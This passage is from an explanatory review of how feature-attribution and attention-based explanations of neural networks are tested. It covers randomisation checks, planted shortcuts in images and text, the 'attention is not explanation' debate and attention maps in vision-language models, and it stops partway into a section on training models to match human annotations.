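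They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, if any. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. Guided Backprop, which had failed the original test, now marked the digit for one network and the added shape for the other. For the paired photographs, it marked the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the untrained one.

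The evidence consists of example maps, not scores, but it shows that Guided Backprop can depend on what a network has learned. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise concludes that failing the test on one task doesn't make a method insensitive to the weights in general. But the original failure still matters when explaining an ordinary photo classifier, because a map that a random network would also have produced gives no information about what the classifier learned.

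Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the similarity measure. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and *C* is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.1 and *C* is 0.01. Two patches with a covariance of 0.08 give 0.17 / 0.21 ≈ 0.81, and two patches of unrelated noise give 0.01 / 0.21 ≈ 0.05. The test counts low similarity as success, so a method that returned random numbers would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason that gradient maps did so well.

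The choice of similarity measure also affects the result. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new network design and found the maps more similar under ordinary (Pearson) correlation than under rank correlation.

Binder and colleagues also object to the order of randomisation. The test starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their learned weights until late. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it either, whether its weights are learned or random. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised.

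Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. Suppose a layer receives two groups with the same number of values, and the values in one group are ten times as large as those in the other. A theorem in the paper implies that if random weights give the stronger group a positive total, the weaker group's total will match or exceed it only about 3% of the time. Some networks have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet categories remained clearly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should change little as well.

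These problems help to explain why the randomisation test can contradict removal tests. Guided Backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation did badly on it. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches of each picture, both methods clearly beat gradients, gradients multiplied by pixel values, and Integrated Gradients. Removal tests also have faults, as the researchers acknowledge, so this result doesn't settle which ranking is right.

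Binder and colleagues would keep the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check on whether random weights affect a map, and stop using it to rank methods. That seems right, because a map that stays the same when every weight is random can't be explaining what the network learned, but a map that changes may just be noise. The check has also given similar results elsewhere. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights.

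### Planting a cue and checking that the model uses it

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They made 1,000 pictures for each combination of ten objects and ten scenes. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then removed the object or the scene to confirm what each network needed.

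| Test pictures | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so each network depends on its own part of the picture and is slightly more accurate when the other part is absent. A faithful method should give a pasted dog a much higher score for the object network than for the scene network. Of the methods that produce maps, GradCAM showed the largest difference. Guided Backprop tended to give similar scores for both networks.

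In another experiment, Yang and Kim varied how useful the dog was for identifying the scene. They trained ten scene networks, pasting dogs into every picture of one scene category for the first network, two categories for the second, and so on up to all ten. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every category had dogs, it lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. GradCAM's score for the dog fell as the networks depended less on it, while Guided Backprop outlined the dog every time.

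They also adjusted the pixels of a dog so that adding it to a scene left the network's output almost unchanged. All methods except GradCAM and plain gradients still scored the dog much higher than the background it covered, in more than 80% of pictures. But plain gradients had distinguished poorly between the object and scene networks, so the best method again depended on the measure.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out a weakness in such designs. A network can ignore a planted cue that predicts the label perfectly if the rest of the picture predicts it too. They re-examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background was supposed to be the cue, and found that a network could reach high accuracy from the background alone, the animal alone or both. Yang and Kim's removal check partly answers this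 objection, since accuracy fell without the dog. But the network still recognised 78% of the bamboo forests, so the check can't show how much weight any one map should give the dog.

Zhou and colleagues solve this by making everything except the cue useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two easily confused bird species, such as two kinds of tern, and labeled each photograph positive or negative at random with equal probability. Then they added a cue, such as a watermark, to every positive photograph. Because the birds no longer predict the labels, a network that does well on new photographs must be relying on the cue or its absence.

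Researchers trained 100 networks using watermarks, blur, noise, and changes in brightness or hue as cues. About 70% of the networks reached more than 95% accuracy. An explanation map for one of these networks should put almost all of its weight on the region where the cue can appear. The best of the five methods tested, SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, put 69% of its weight on these regions, which covered 40% of the picture on average. That is only about halfway from an evenly spread map to a correct one.

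The methods were often worse at showing that a network had relied on the absence of a watermark. A method that hides patches can hide a watermark and record the effect, but it has a harder time creating one where there is none. SHAP also gave more weight to watermarks in larger type, although all the networks in the comparison relied on their watermarks. This is unfortunate, because people need the most help with cues they can't easily see.

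### Planted shortcuts in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted cues in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They inserted made-up words into copies of existing texts, and these words determined the label. In the simplest version, one made-up word means "positive" and another means "negative". In a harder version, such a word determines the label only if a third made-up word is also present. In the last version, both words always appear, and their order determines the label.

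The researchers added these examples to the original data, making each dataset 20% larger, and trained two kinds of network, an LSTM and BERT. On ordinary texts, networks trained with the shortcut were almost as accurate as networks trained on the original data alone. On new texts where only the shortcut predicted the label, the networks trained with the shortcut scored at least 99.7%, while the others scored 50%. The made-up words must therefore be the most important words in the new texts for the networks trained with the shortcut, and a faithful method should rank them first.

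The table shows each method's precision, the share of its top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut, on short film reviews. The researchers looked at the top word for the single-word shortcut and the top two for the ordered pair.

| Method | LSTM, single word | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single word | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, average | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
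| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 variants | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

The first two rows use the same gradients but reduce them to scores differently. These networks represent each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which has to be reduced to one score. If the list is 3 and −3, its average is 0, but its length is √(9 + 9) ≈ 4.2. With BERT, taking the length found the shortcut almost every time, while taking the average missed it more than half the time.

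Multiplying the gradient by the input worked well for the LSTM but badly for BERT, while using the length of the gradient identified only about half of the ordered pair for the LSTM and all of it for BERT. Smaller choices also mattered, since starting Integrated Gradients from BERT's mask token instead of zeros raised its precision on the single word from 0.29 to 0.71. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so small differences are weak evidence, but most of the differences here are large.

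Zhou and colleagues also tried random labels on text. They changed every article in a beer review to "the" if the label was positive and to "a" if it was negative. The network labeled more than 97% of new reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention weight. Their average share of the attention weight over 11 training runs was 10.3%.

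Networks that first select a rationale and then answer from it did much better, selecting the articles almost perfectly in most cases. But when the researchers made the articles in one half of each review informative and those in the other half useless, these networks sometimes selected the useless ones too. A reader of such a rationale would wrongly conclude that all the highlighted articles had mattered.

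### Cues that nobody suspects

In all these tests, the tester knows which cue to look for. In practice, people often make maps because they don't know whether a model uses a shortcut, or which one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the pictures of one category.

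To check that a model relied on the tag, they took pictures that it had placed in other categories, added the tag and counted how often its answer switched to the tagged category. They classed a model as reliant if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue. Then they used SSIM to compare each model's maps of tagged pictures with an ideal map that marks only the tag.

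| Method | Hand X-rays, model relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

When models rely on the tag, the methods' maps resemble the ideal map of the tag, and Guided Backprop's resemble it most. But the maps of normal models also resemble it, and for the dogs, the gradient maps resemble it slightly more when the model doesn't use the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. The methods also struggled with the blurred background, even when the tester knew about it.

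The researchers imitated a tester who doesn't suspect the tag by comparing the maps of normal models and models that rely on the tag, using pictures without it. Guided Backprop's maps were fairly similar, at 0.64 to 0.75, so a tester would have had little reason to suspect the tag. The other methods' maps were less similar, at 0.32 to 0.42, mostly within the range that the researchers call weak similarity. The researchers still conclude that these methods don't reveal an unknown cue.

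The conclusion is plausible, but these scores are poor evidence for it. Binder and colleagues showed that noisy maps get low SSIM scores whatever the models do. Someone inspecting a single model also has no normal counterpart to compare it with. More basically, a map of an untagged picture cannot highlight a tag, so a tester has to come across a tagged picture, notice the tag and wonder whether it matters.

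The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Participants who hadn't been told about possible shortcuts didn't clearly reject the models that relied on them, whichever type of explanation they saw. Among participants who had been told, only those using TCAV clearly rejected these models. TCAV measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept that the tester names in advance, so it too requires the tester to suspect a particular shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and uses a different scoring method to argue that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues.

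### What the CLEVR-XAI masks represent

Arras and colleagues used computer-drawn scenes to compare ten explanation methods, and some of their results contradicted earlier comparisons. These scenes don't offer the same kind of certainty as a planted cue, though they may seem to, because their masks record which object a question is about. The program would supply the same mask for every network, including one that ignored the picture.

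Suppose the question asks what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, and the scene also contains a larger cyan sphere. A network may have to compare the two to tell which is the tiny one. If it does, a faithful map would give some weight to the larger sphere and score lower for it, because the mask covers only the tiny one. A person marking the picture would probably choose the same region as the mask. CLEVR-XAI scores therefore partly measure plausibility, even though a program makes the masks. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* also treats agreement with reference regions as plausibility when another AI model, rather than a person, has marked them.

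The masks are still better grounded than most human annotations, because a network that answers accurately almost has to use the right object in such bare scenes. Testers could check this for a given network by redrawing the sphere in rubber instead of metal and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depends on the sphere, though it may depend on other things too. The check would also help research that uses the masks as training targets, as Ying and colleagues do.

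### From planted cues to natural ones

Yang and Kim admit that a method that succeeds on their pasted objects may still fail on natural photographs. They argue that the test is still useful, because a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. The text results cast doubt on this, because failure on one network didn't predict failure on another. Multiplying gradients by the input found only 29% to 59% of the single-word shortcuts in BERT, depending on the dataset, but all of them in the LSTM. Guided Backprop's results on the randomisation test varied similarly between tasks.

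Natural shortcuts may also be harder to see in an explanation than planted ones. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner may leave slight traces all over an X-ray, and a map can't mark these the way it marks a tag. For text, Bastings and colleagues chose shortcuts made of individual words partly because a reader would struggle to recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

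Another difference is that a natural shortcut usually competes with genuine evidence. Zhou and colleagues imitated this by keeping some of the original bird labels instead of randomizing them all. If 80% of the labels are still correct, a network can get 80% right from the birds and needs the watermark only for the rest. The exact weight the watermark should have is then unknown, but by the rules that define Shapley values, it should get at least 70% of the total if the network's accuracy is near-perfect. As the researchers made the birds more informative, SHAP lowered the watermark's share as expected, but no method they tested showed this trend for the other kinds of cue. The tests with random labels, where the right answer is clearest, are therefore also the least like ordinary use.

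Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it to interpret a real model. Developers would plant a cue in their own data, train a model that has to use it and check that the method highlights it. Since results vary so much between networks and shortcuts, the test model should have the same design as the real one, and the cue should resemble the shortcuts the developers fear. They should also train a second model that never learns the cue and show it the same pictures containing the cue. If the method highlights the cue for both models, it can't show which one relies on it.

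## Attention weights as evidence of what a model used

Zhou and colleagues trained a network to judge beer reviews by their grammatical articles alone, yet "the" and "a" received barely more attention than their share of the words. This is surprising because attention weights are part of the calculation that produces the answer, whereas most other maps come from a separate method applied afterwards. Since 2019, researchers have argued about whether being part of the calculation makes the weights good evidence of what a model relied on.

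### Why the weights look like an explanation

The argument began with fairly simple text classifiers. An encoder turns each word *t* into a list of numbers called a hidden state, *h*ₜ, and the attention mechanism gives that word a weight αₜ. The weights add up to one, and the network answers from the weighted average of the hidden states:

score = θ · (α₁*h*₁ + α₂*h*₂ + …) = α₁*s*₁ + α₂*s*₂ + …

Here θ is a list of learned numbers, and *s*ₜ = θ · *h*ₜ is the score the network would give if word *t* had all the weight. A weight of 0.6 seems to mean that the word supplied 60% of the evidence, but its effect also depends on *s*ₜ. If we remove the word and rescale the other weights so that they add up to one again, the score falls by

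αₜ(*s*ₜ − score) / (1 − αₜ).

Suppose the network divides its attention among three words of a film review and scores the review, with higher scores being more positive. The numbers below give a score of 1.7.

| Word | Weight | *s*ₜ | Change in the score if we remove the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.6 | 2 | −0.45 |
| "gripping" | 0.3 | 2 | −0.13 |
| "drags" | 0.1 | −1 | +0.30 |

"Drags" has a third of the weight of "gripping" but more than twice the effect. Removing a word whose *s*ₜ equaled the overall score would not change that score, even if the word had 90% of the weight.

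A second problem is that each attention weight applies to the hidden state at one position in the text, and that state may contain information from other positions. Many of these classifiers use an LSTM that reads the text in both directions and carries information from word to word. In "what a waste of time it was", the hidden state at "was" may contain much of what the network took from "waste".

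Transformers mix information across positions in every layer, using many attention heads in parallel. After the first layer, no position represents only its own word or image patch. To get a single attention map, one has to pick a layer and a head or average over them, and each choice can give a different map.

### Different weights, same output

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tests whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance and whether different weights lead to a different output. Jain and Wallace would expect both if the weights explained a prediction.

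For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means about 70% of the pairs are in the same order. They also compared the LSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word without information from the others. The table gives the average τ between attention weights and gradients, with a range where the average differs between the two classes of text.

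| Texts | LSTM | Encoder without mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentences from film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Newsgroup posts on hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital notes on anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| Questions that need two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 |

Mixing between positions seems to be a large part of the reason. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, so without mixing, changing one word alters only that word's hidden state. The word's gradient is then its attention weight multiplied by a term for that word, and the gradient and attention rankings tend to agree. In an LSTM, the change also spreads to the hidden states of other words, each with its own attention weight. The rankings from leaving words out showed a similar gap, with τ about 0.375 higher on average for the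 encoder without mixing.

A low correlation doesn't show which of the two rankings is wrong, and gradients and leave-one-out tests also have faults. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that these measures aren't enough to interpret a network, but they point out that the two measures correlated better with each other than attention did with either, by more than 0.2 on average.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights at random among the words of a text. Then they searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that left the output almost unchanged. For one negative film review, random shuffling changed the network's output by a median of only 0.006. The original weights highlighted "waste" and gave an output of 0.01, close to a certain negative. The alternative weights highlighted "was" and also gave 0.01. Jain and Wallace found such alternatives for a great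 many texts. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the output, so the original heatmap is misleading.

The formula above shows how this can happen. If the LSTM has spread the verdict through the whole text, *s*ₜ is about the same at every position, and any weights that add up to one give about the same score. The example shows that a heatmap of the weights can be close to arbitrary, which is a serious objection to displaying one. But it doesn't show that the network ignored "waste", which may still have caused the verdict through the hidden states of the words around it.

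Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), set some attention weights to zero instead of rearranging them, rescaled the rest and checked whether the network's decision changed. *AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes an alternative to attention maps, summarises their finding as attention being only a noisy predictor of the importance of inputs. That is a milder verdict than Jain and Wallace's, because a noisy predictor still gives some information about importance. The test does not change the hidden states, so information from a word can still reach the output through the hidden states of neighbouring words after its own weight is removed.

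### What the alternative weights prove

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the low correlations convincing but disputed the conclusion from the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and searched for new weights separately for each text. A film review in their data averages 179 words, and the output is a single number, so it is easy to find other weights that produce it. Finding them does not show that any trained network would compute those weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can offer *an* explanation without being the only possible one.

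They then proposed four tests. In the first, they trained the same LSTMs with equal weights on all words. If a network does as well without learned attention, rearranging its attention proves little. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. With equal weights, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for recognising diabetes in hospital notes and from 0.902 to 0.879 for film reviews. It barely changed for news articles (0.964 to 0.960) or newsgroup posts (0.942 to 0.934), so they dropped these two datasets as useless for the debate.

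Anyone who plans to show people attention maps from a network of this kind should probably run the check first, since it is easy to repeat. The result supports Jain and Wallace's argument as much as it weakens it, because someone looking at a heatmap of a news article can't tell that the network didn't need the weights.

In the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary by chance. The weights stayed surprisingly similar for single sentences from film reviews. For hospital notes without a diabetes diagnosis, they varied so much between networks that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less remarkable.

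In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a network to give the same predictions as the original but with attention weights as different as possible. The network had to compute these weights from the text, using one set of learned parameters for the whole dataset. They found alternative weights this way, but less extreme ones than Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately.

Finally, they gave the weights to a much simpler network that processes each word separately and must use those weights to combine the words. The table shows its F1 scores.

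| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The results show that learned attention is not arbitrary. The original LSTM's weights were more useful than the ones the simple network learned. The alternative weights were much worse on three of the four datasets, and on film reviews they were even worse than equal weights.

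But this test, like Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, uses a different network from the one that produced the weights. It shows that the weights pick out words useful for the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe this as a measure of importance that doesn't depend on the model, whereas a faithful map has to describe a particular model. An LSTM could put its weight on useful words and still base its answer on information carried to those positions from elsewhere.

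Neither side settled whether attention is faithful. Jain and Wallace showed that the output often doesn't depend on the particular weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights nonetheless contain information about the task. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why developers would use attention to find out how much each input word mattered when other methods, such as gradients and LIME, are designed to calculate that. Those methods need testing too, as the results on planted cues show, but they at least take account of the whole path from the input to the output.

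### Finding the heads that matter

A vision-language model (VLM) joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder turns the image into tokens, one for each patch or small group of patches. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step every head in every layer distributes attention over the image tokens and the text so far. LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied VLM, has 1,024 heads.

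Only some attention heads help to locate things. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) compares attention maps for a model asked to draw a box around a named object. Attention averaged over all heads concentrated on the object, as did attention averaged over just twenty selected heads. Masking the selected heads eliminated the attention on the object and caused the model to put the box in the wrong place. This is causal evidence that the attention of these heads matters, at least when the task is to locate something.

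Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, choose heads separately for each word of the answer. They estimate how much the word's score would fall if a head could no longer attend to the image tokens that support the word. Blocking each head in turn would take too long, so they use an approximation with the same form as the removal formula above, with gradients in place of *s*ₜ. For the word "sheep" in one caption, the method kept 71 of LLaVA's 1,024 heads. When they did block heads, in tests on six VLMs, blocking the selected heads affected the word more than blocking heads chosen by five other criteria.

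Their maps also show how a comparison with human judgement could mislead. In a caption about a woman leading a horse, the map for the "a" before "horse" already highlights the horse. An annotator would be unlikely to mark any region as the reason for "a", and an earlier evaluation measure penalises maps that highlight anything for such words. But the model may well be using that region to prepare the next word. Wahba and colleagues propose testing this by covering the region highlighted for each article and checking whether the next noun becomes less probable.

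Without such a selection, a large part of a VLM's attention map may be unrelated to the question. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studies "sinks", image tokens outside the relevant object that receive at least a hundred times the attention they would get if attention were spread evenly. After the researchers removed the sinks from the calculation, the most-attended token was often on the relevant object. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) reports that attention in four VLMs concentrates along the borders of the image.

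### Necessary for the answer, uninformative about whether it is right

People may also use an attention map to judge whether to trust an answer. A single bright spot looks more reassuring than a scattered pattern. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, using three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL.

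They described the shape of each map in two ways. One was its entropy,

*H* = −Σ *m*ᵢ log *m*ᵢ,

where *m*ᵢ is the share of attention on patch *i*. Entropy is 0 if all the attention is on one patch and log 4 ≈ 1.39 if it is spread evenly over four. The other was the number of separate bright regions beyond the first. Across 3,090 questions, the correlation with whether the answer was correct was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of regions. With 95% confidence, neither correlation was larger than about 0.05 in either direction.

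These measures describe the shape of the attention but not its location, so a sharp spot on the dog and an equally sharp spot on the sky have the same entropy. Mann and colleagues did not measure how much attention overlapped with regions that people had marked, so such overlap could still be informative. Their result does show that a compact heatmap is no reason to trust an answer. When they asked PaliGemma whether a dog was wearing a collar, its attention formed a single compact region, but the model wrongly answered no.

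The attended patches did matter, though. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. A model can need the patches it attends to even if the sharpness of its attention map gives no information about whether its answer is right. For example, a model could focus on one compact region for every question and get 60 out of 100 right. Covering that region might make all 60 correct answers wrong, but the maps for the 40 questions it already got wrong would be just as sharp.

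A drop of 8 to 11 points is hard to judge without knowing the drop from masking a random 30% of the patches. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) includes such a control for a model with a component built to select image regions. Masking the regions with the most attention lowered the model's accuracy by 47.3 points, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it by 6.1. The size of the drop also depends on the questions. Lan and Walter (2026) found in *Seeing without Looking* that removing a substantial fraction of the image tokens hardly changed scores on a popular test for hallucinated objects.

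Redundant evidence can also hide a region's role. According to *AnswerMap*, Song and colleagues found in *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (2026) that the faithfulness of attention varies from input to input, and that often no single attended region is necessary. If so, an average over many questions is weak evidence of how faithful any particular map is.

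To find better signs of correctness inside the models, Mann and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a hidden state whether the answer was right. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On questions about whether an object is present, the probes reached 0.956 for LLaVA, 0.971 for Qwen2-VL and 0.738 for PaliGemma. Entropy and the number of regions scored between 0.501 and 0.505.

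A more elaborate classifier using attention from 32 layers did reach 0.725, so attention contains some information about correctness, though not in a form visible in a heatmap. Mann and colleagues recommend replacing heatmaps with probes as a trust signal. That makes sense for deciding which answers to check, but a probe doesn't show what an answer was based on, which is what people want from an explanation.

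### Attention in the right place

In *Mind's Eye*, Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) gave VLMs visual puzzles such as paper folding and mental rotation, with the answer options drawn in the picture. For 200 puzzles, they calculated the average share of attention that fell on the correct option while the model wrote out its reasoning. The correlation between this share and getting the puzzle right was 0.34, rising to 0.41 after they corrected for background patches that attract attention whatever the question.

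These correlations are much stronger than those for the shape of attention, but they account for only 12% to 17% of the variation in correctness. When the model was right, the correct option received 0.24 of the attention, compared with 0.16 for the others. When it was wrong, the option it chose received 0.18 and the correct one 0.17, a difference that could easily be chance. This makes it less likely that attention simply follows whichever option the model is about to choose, since wrongly chosen options would then also have received noticeably more attention than the others.

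Sinha and colleagues conclude that attention to the right option is necessary but not sufficient for solving a puzzle. They say it isn't sufficient because accuracy was only 35.7% even in the quarter of puzzles where the correct option got the most attention. That figure is hard to reconcile with their others, because the model solved 87 of the 200 puzzles (43.5%), and a positive correlation between attention and accuracy should put the top quarter above that average. The claim that attention is necessary also goes beyond their evidence, because they didn't block it to see whether the model would fail.

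The written reasoning was also a poor guide to where the model's attention fell. When the text mentioned something visible, such as "option A" or a shape, only 18% of the attention fell on the region it referred to.

Vision-language models (VLMs) often attend to the evidence in a photograph and still get the answer wrong. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) used a dataset in which people had marked the region containing the evidence for each answer. In LLaVA, the first layer spread attention almost evenly over the picture, while layers 16 to 26 concentrated on small regions that matched the marked evidence. Across several families of VLMs, the deeper layers gave the evidence much more attention than the rest of the picture, whether the answer was right or wrong.

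A high agreement score for these layers would therefore give no warning of a wrong answer. Similarly, *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes models whose attention falls on the right object while their text gives that object the wrong attribute. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) also finds that, in all four models it examines, made-up objects receive almost as much attention as objects actually in the picture.

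Liu and colleagues take the result to mean that the models perceive the evidence but fail to use it. Attention alone can't establish that the models perceive it. Attention shows that a head gave weight to certain tokens, but the information the head collected from them may have been incomplete or wrong.

They have better evidence from an experiment in which they picked the layers that best matched human markings, used their attention to highlight part of the picture, and gave the model the highlighted version. Accuracy improved for several families of VLMs without further training, so the highlighted regions evidently contained useful information that the models had not fully used. In this unusual use of agreement with people, the maps helped because they didn't show what the original wrong answers had been based on.

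In Zhang's comparison with human gaze, the maps from the models' layers matched human gaze less well than the points the models named. But when a model's task was to search for an object, its maps were closer to the gaze of people searching than to that of people viewing freely, and the reverse held when its task was free viewing. The attention weights therefore reflect the task to some extent. Ranking the maps and the named points by agreement with people would still lead us to prefer the model's statement about where it would look over maps taken from its computation.

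### Asking about one strip at a time

*AnswerMap* avoids attention weights altogether. It cuts the picture into, say, eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows the model each strip on its own, and asks whether the thing in question is in it. The map combines the probabilities of "yes":

*M*ᵢⱼ = *p*ᵢ(row) × *p*ⱼ(column).

If the model gives 0.9 for the third row and 0.8 for the fifth column, the cell where they cross scores 0.72. An 8 by 8 map takes 16 questions, while covering one cell at a time takes 65 runs of the model. The method needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so it also works for models whose internal numbers are not public, and it has been demonstrated on GPT-6-sol. One weakness is that when two objects are in opposite corners, the two empty corners also score high, because the map records which rows and columns contain a match but not which pairs.

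The researchers test maps in two ways. First, they ask the model to point to the object, and they calculate how often the map ranks that point above a random cell. Second, they grey out the map's eight highest cells and count how many previously correct answers change. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B. The last two columns are for questions about text in photographs (TextVQA) and about objects and their relations (GQA).

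| Map | Agreement with the model's own point (chance is 0.5) | Changed answers, TextVQA | Changed answers, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap*, 8 by 8 | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Covering one cell at a time | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Plain attention did worse than chance at finding the model's own point, which the researchers attribute to attention sinks. On GQA, greying out the cells with the most attention changed fewer answers than greying out random cells. Attention combined with gradients did much better, as expected if a region's effect depends on both its attention weight and the information a head takes from it. However, the comparison used whole layers or combinations of layers, and selecting heads as in *WISH* might have worked better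 than plain attention did here.

In the deletion test, *AnswerMap*'s lead over covering cells nearly disappears on the three other models tested. On Qwen3-VL-30B, for instance, it changed 45.8% of the answers, compared with 45.0% for covering cells. Its main advantage on these models is that it needs a quarter as many runs.

The map also seems to distinguish real objects from invented ones, which attention did poorly in *Same Attention, Different Truths*. The model said an object was present 4,006 times and was wrong in 223 of those cases. The highest value on the map separated the correct claims from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.833.

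The researchers say that the method guarantees reliance on the image, because the strips differ only in what they show. That is true of the map, but the model may reach its ordinary answer to the full picture in a different way. Suppose a VLM says that a banana is yellow because bananas usually are. It will still recognise the banana in the strips, and *AnswerMap* will highlight it. The map would agree with a human annotator but give the wrong explanation of why the model answered as it did.

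The test with the model's own point would not catch this, since pointing at the banana and recognising it in a strip rely on the same ability. The deletion test might, because the answer would still be "yellow" after the banana was deleted. On GQA, 77.6% of the correct answers stayed the same when the region that *AnswerMap* marked was deleted. In some of these pictures, the eight grey cells probably left part of the object visible, or the surroundings revealed the answer. In others, the model may not have needed the region.

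## Training a model to match human annotations

A network may answer that a banana is yellow without using the image. Researchers can try to correct this by rewarding the network during training when its attribution map marks the same place as human annotations of the banana. Agreement with people is then a training objective rather than a test. Such training has raised accuracy on test sets whose distribution differs from that of the training data, and researchers at first credited better visual grounding. Control experiments later showed that random annotations could raise accuracy just as much.

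### Penalising the wrong reasons

Training works by lowering a number called the loss, which is high when the network gives correct answers a low probability. In 2017, Ross and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for relying on the wrong part of the input. For one training example, it is

penalty = λ Σᵢ ( *A*ᵢ · ∂(Σₖ log *ŷ*ₖ)/∂*x*ᵢ )²

*x*ᵢ is one input value, such as a pixel, and *ŷ*ₖ is the probability the network gives to answer *k*. *A*ᵢ is 1 if an annotator marked the value as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The penalty is large when slight changes to values marked irrelevant would change the network's output, and λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to getting the answers right.

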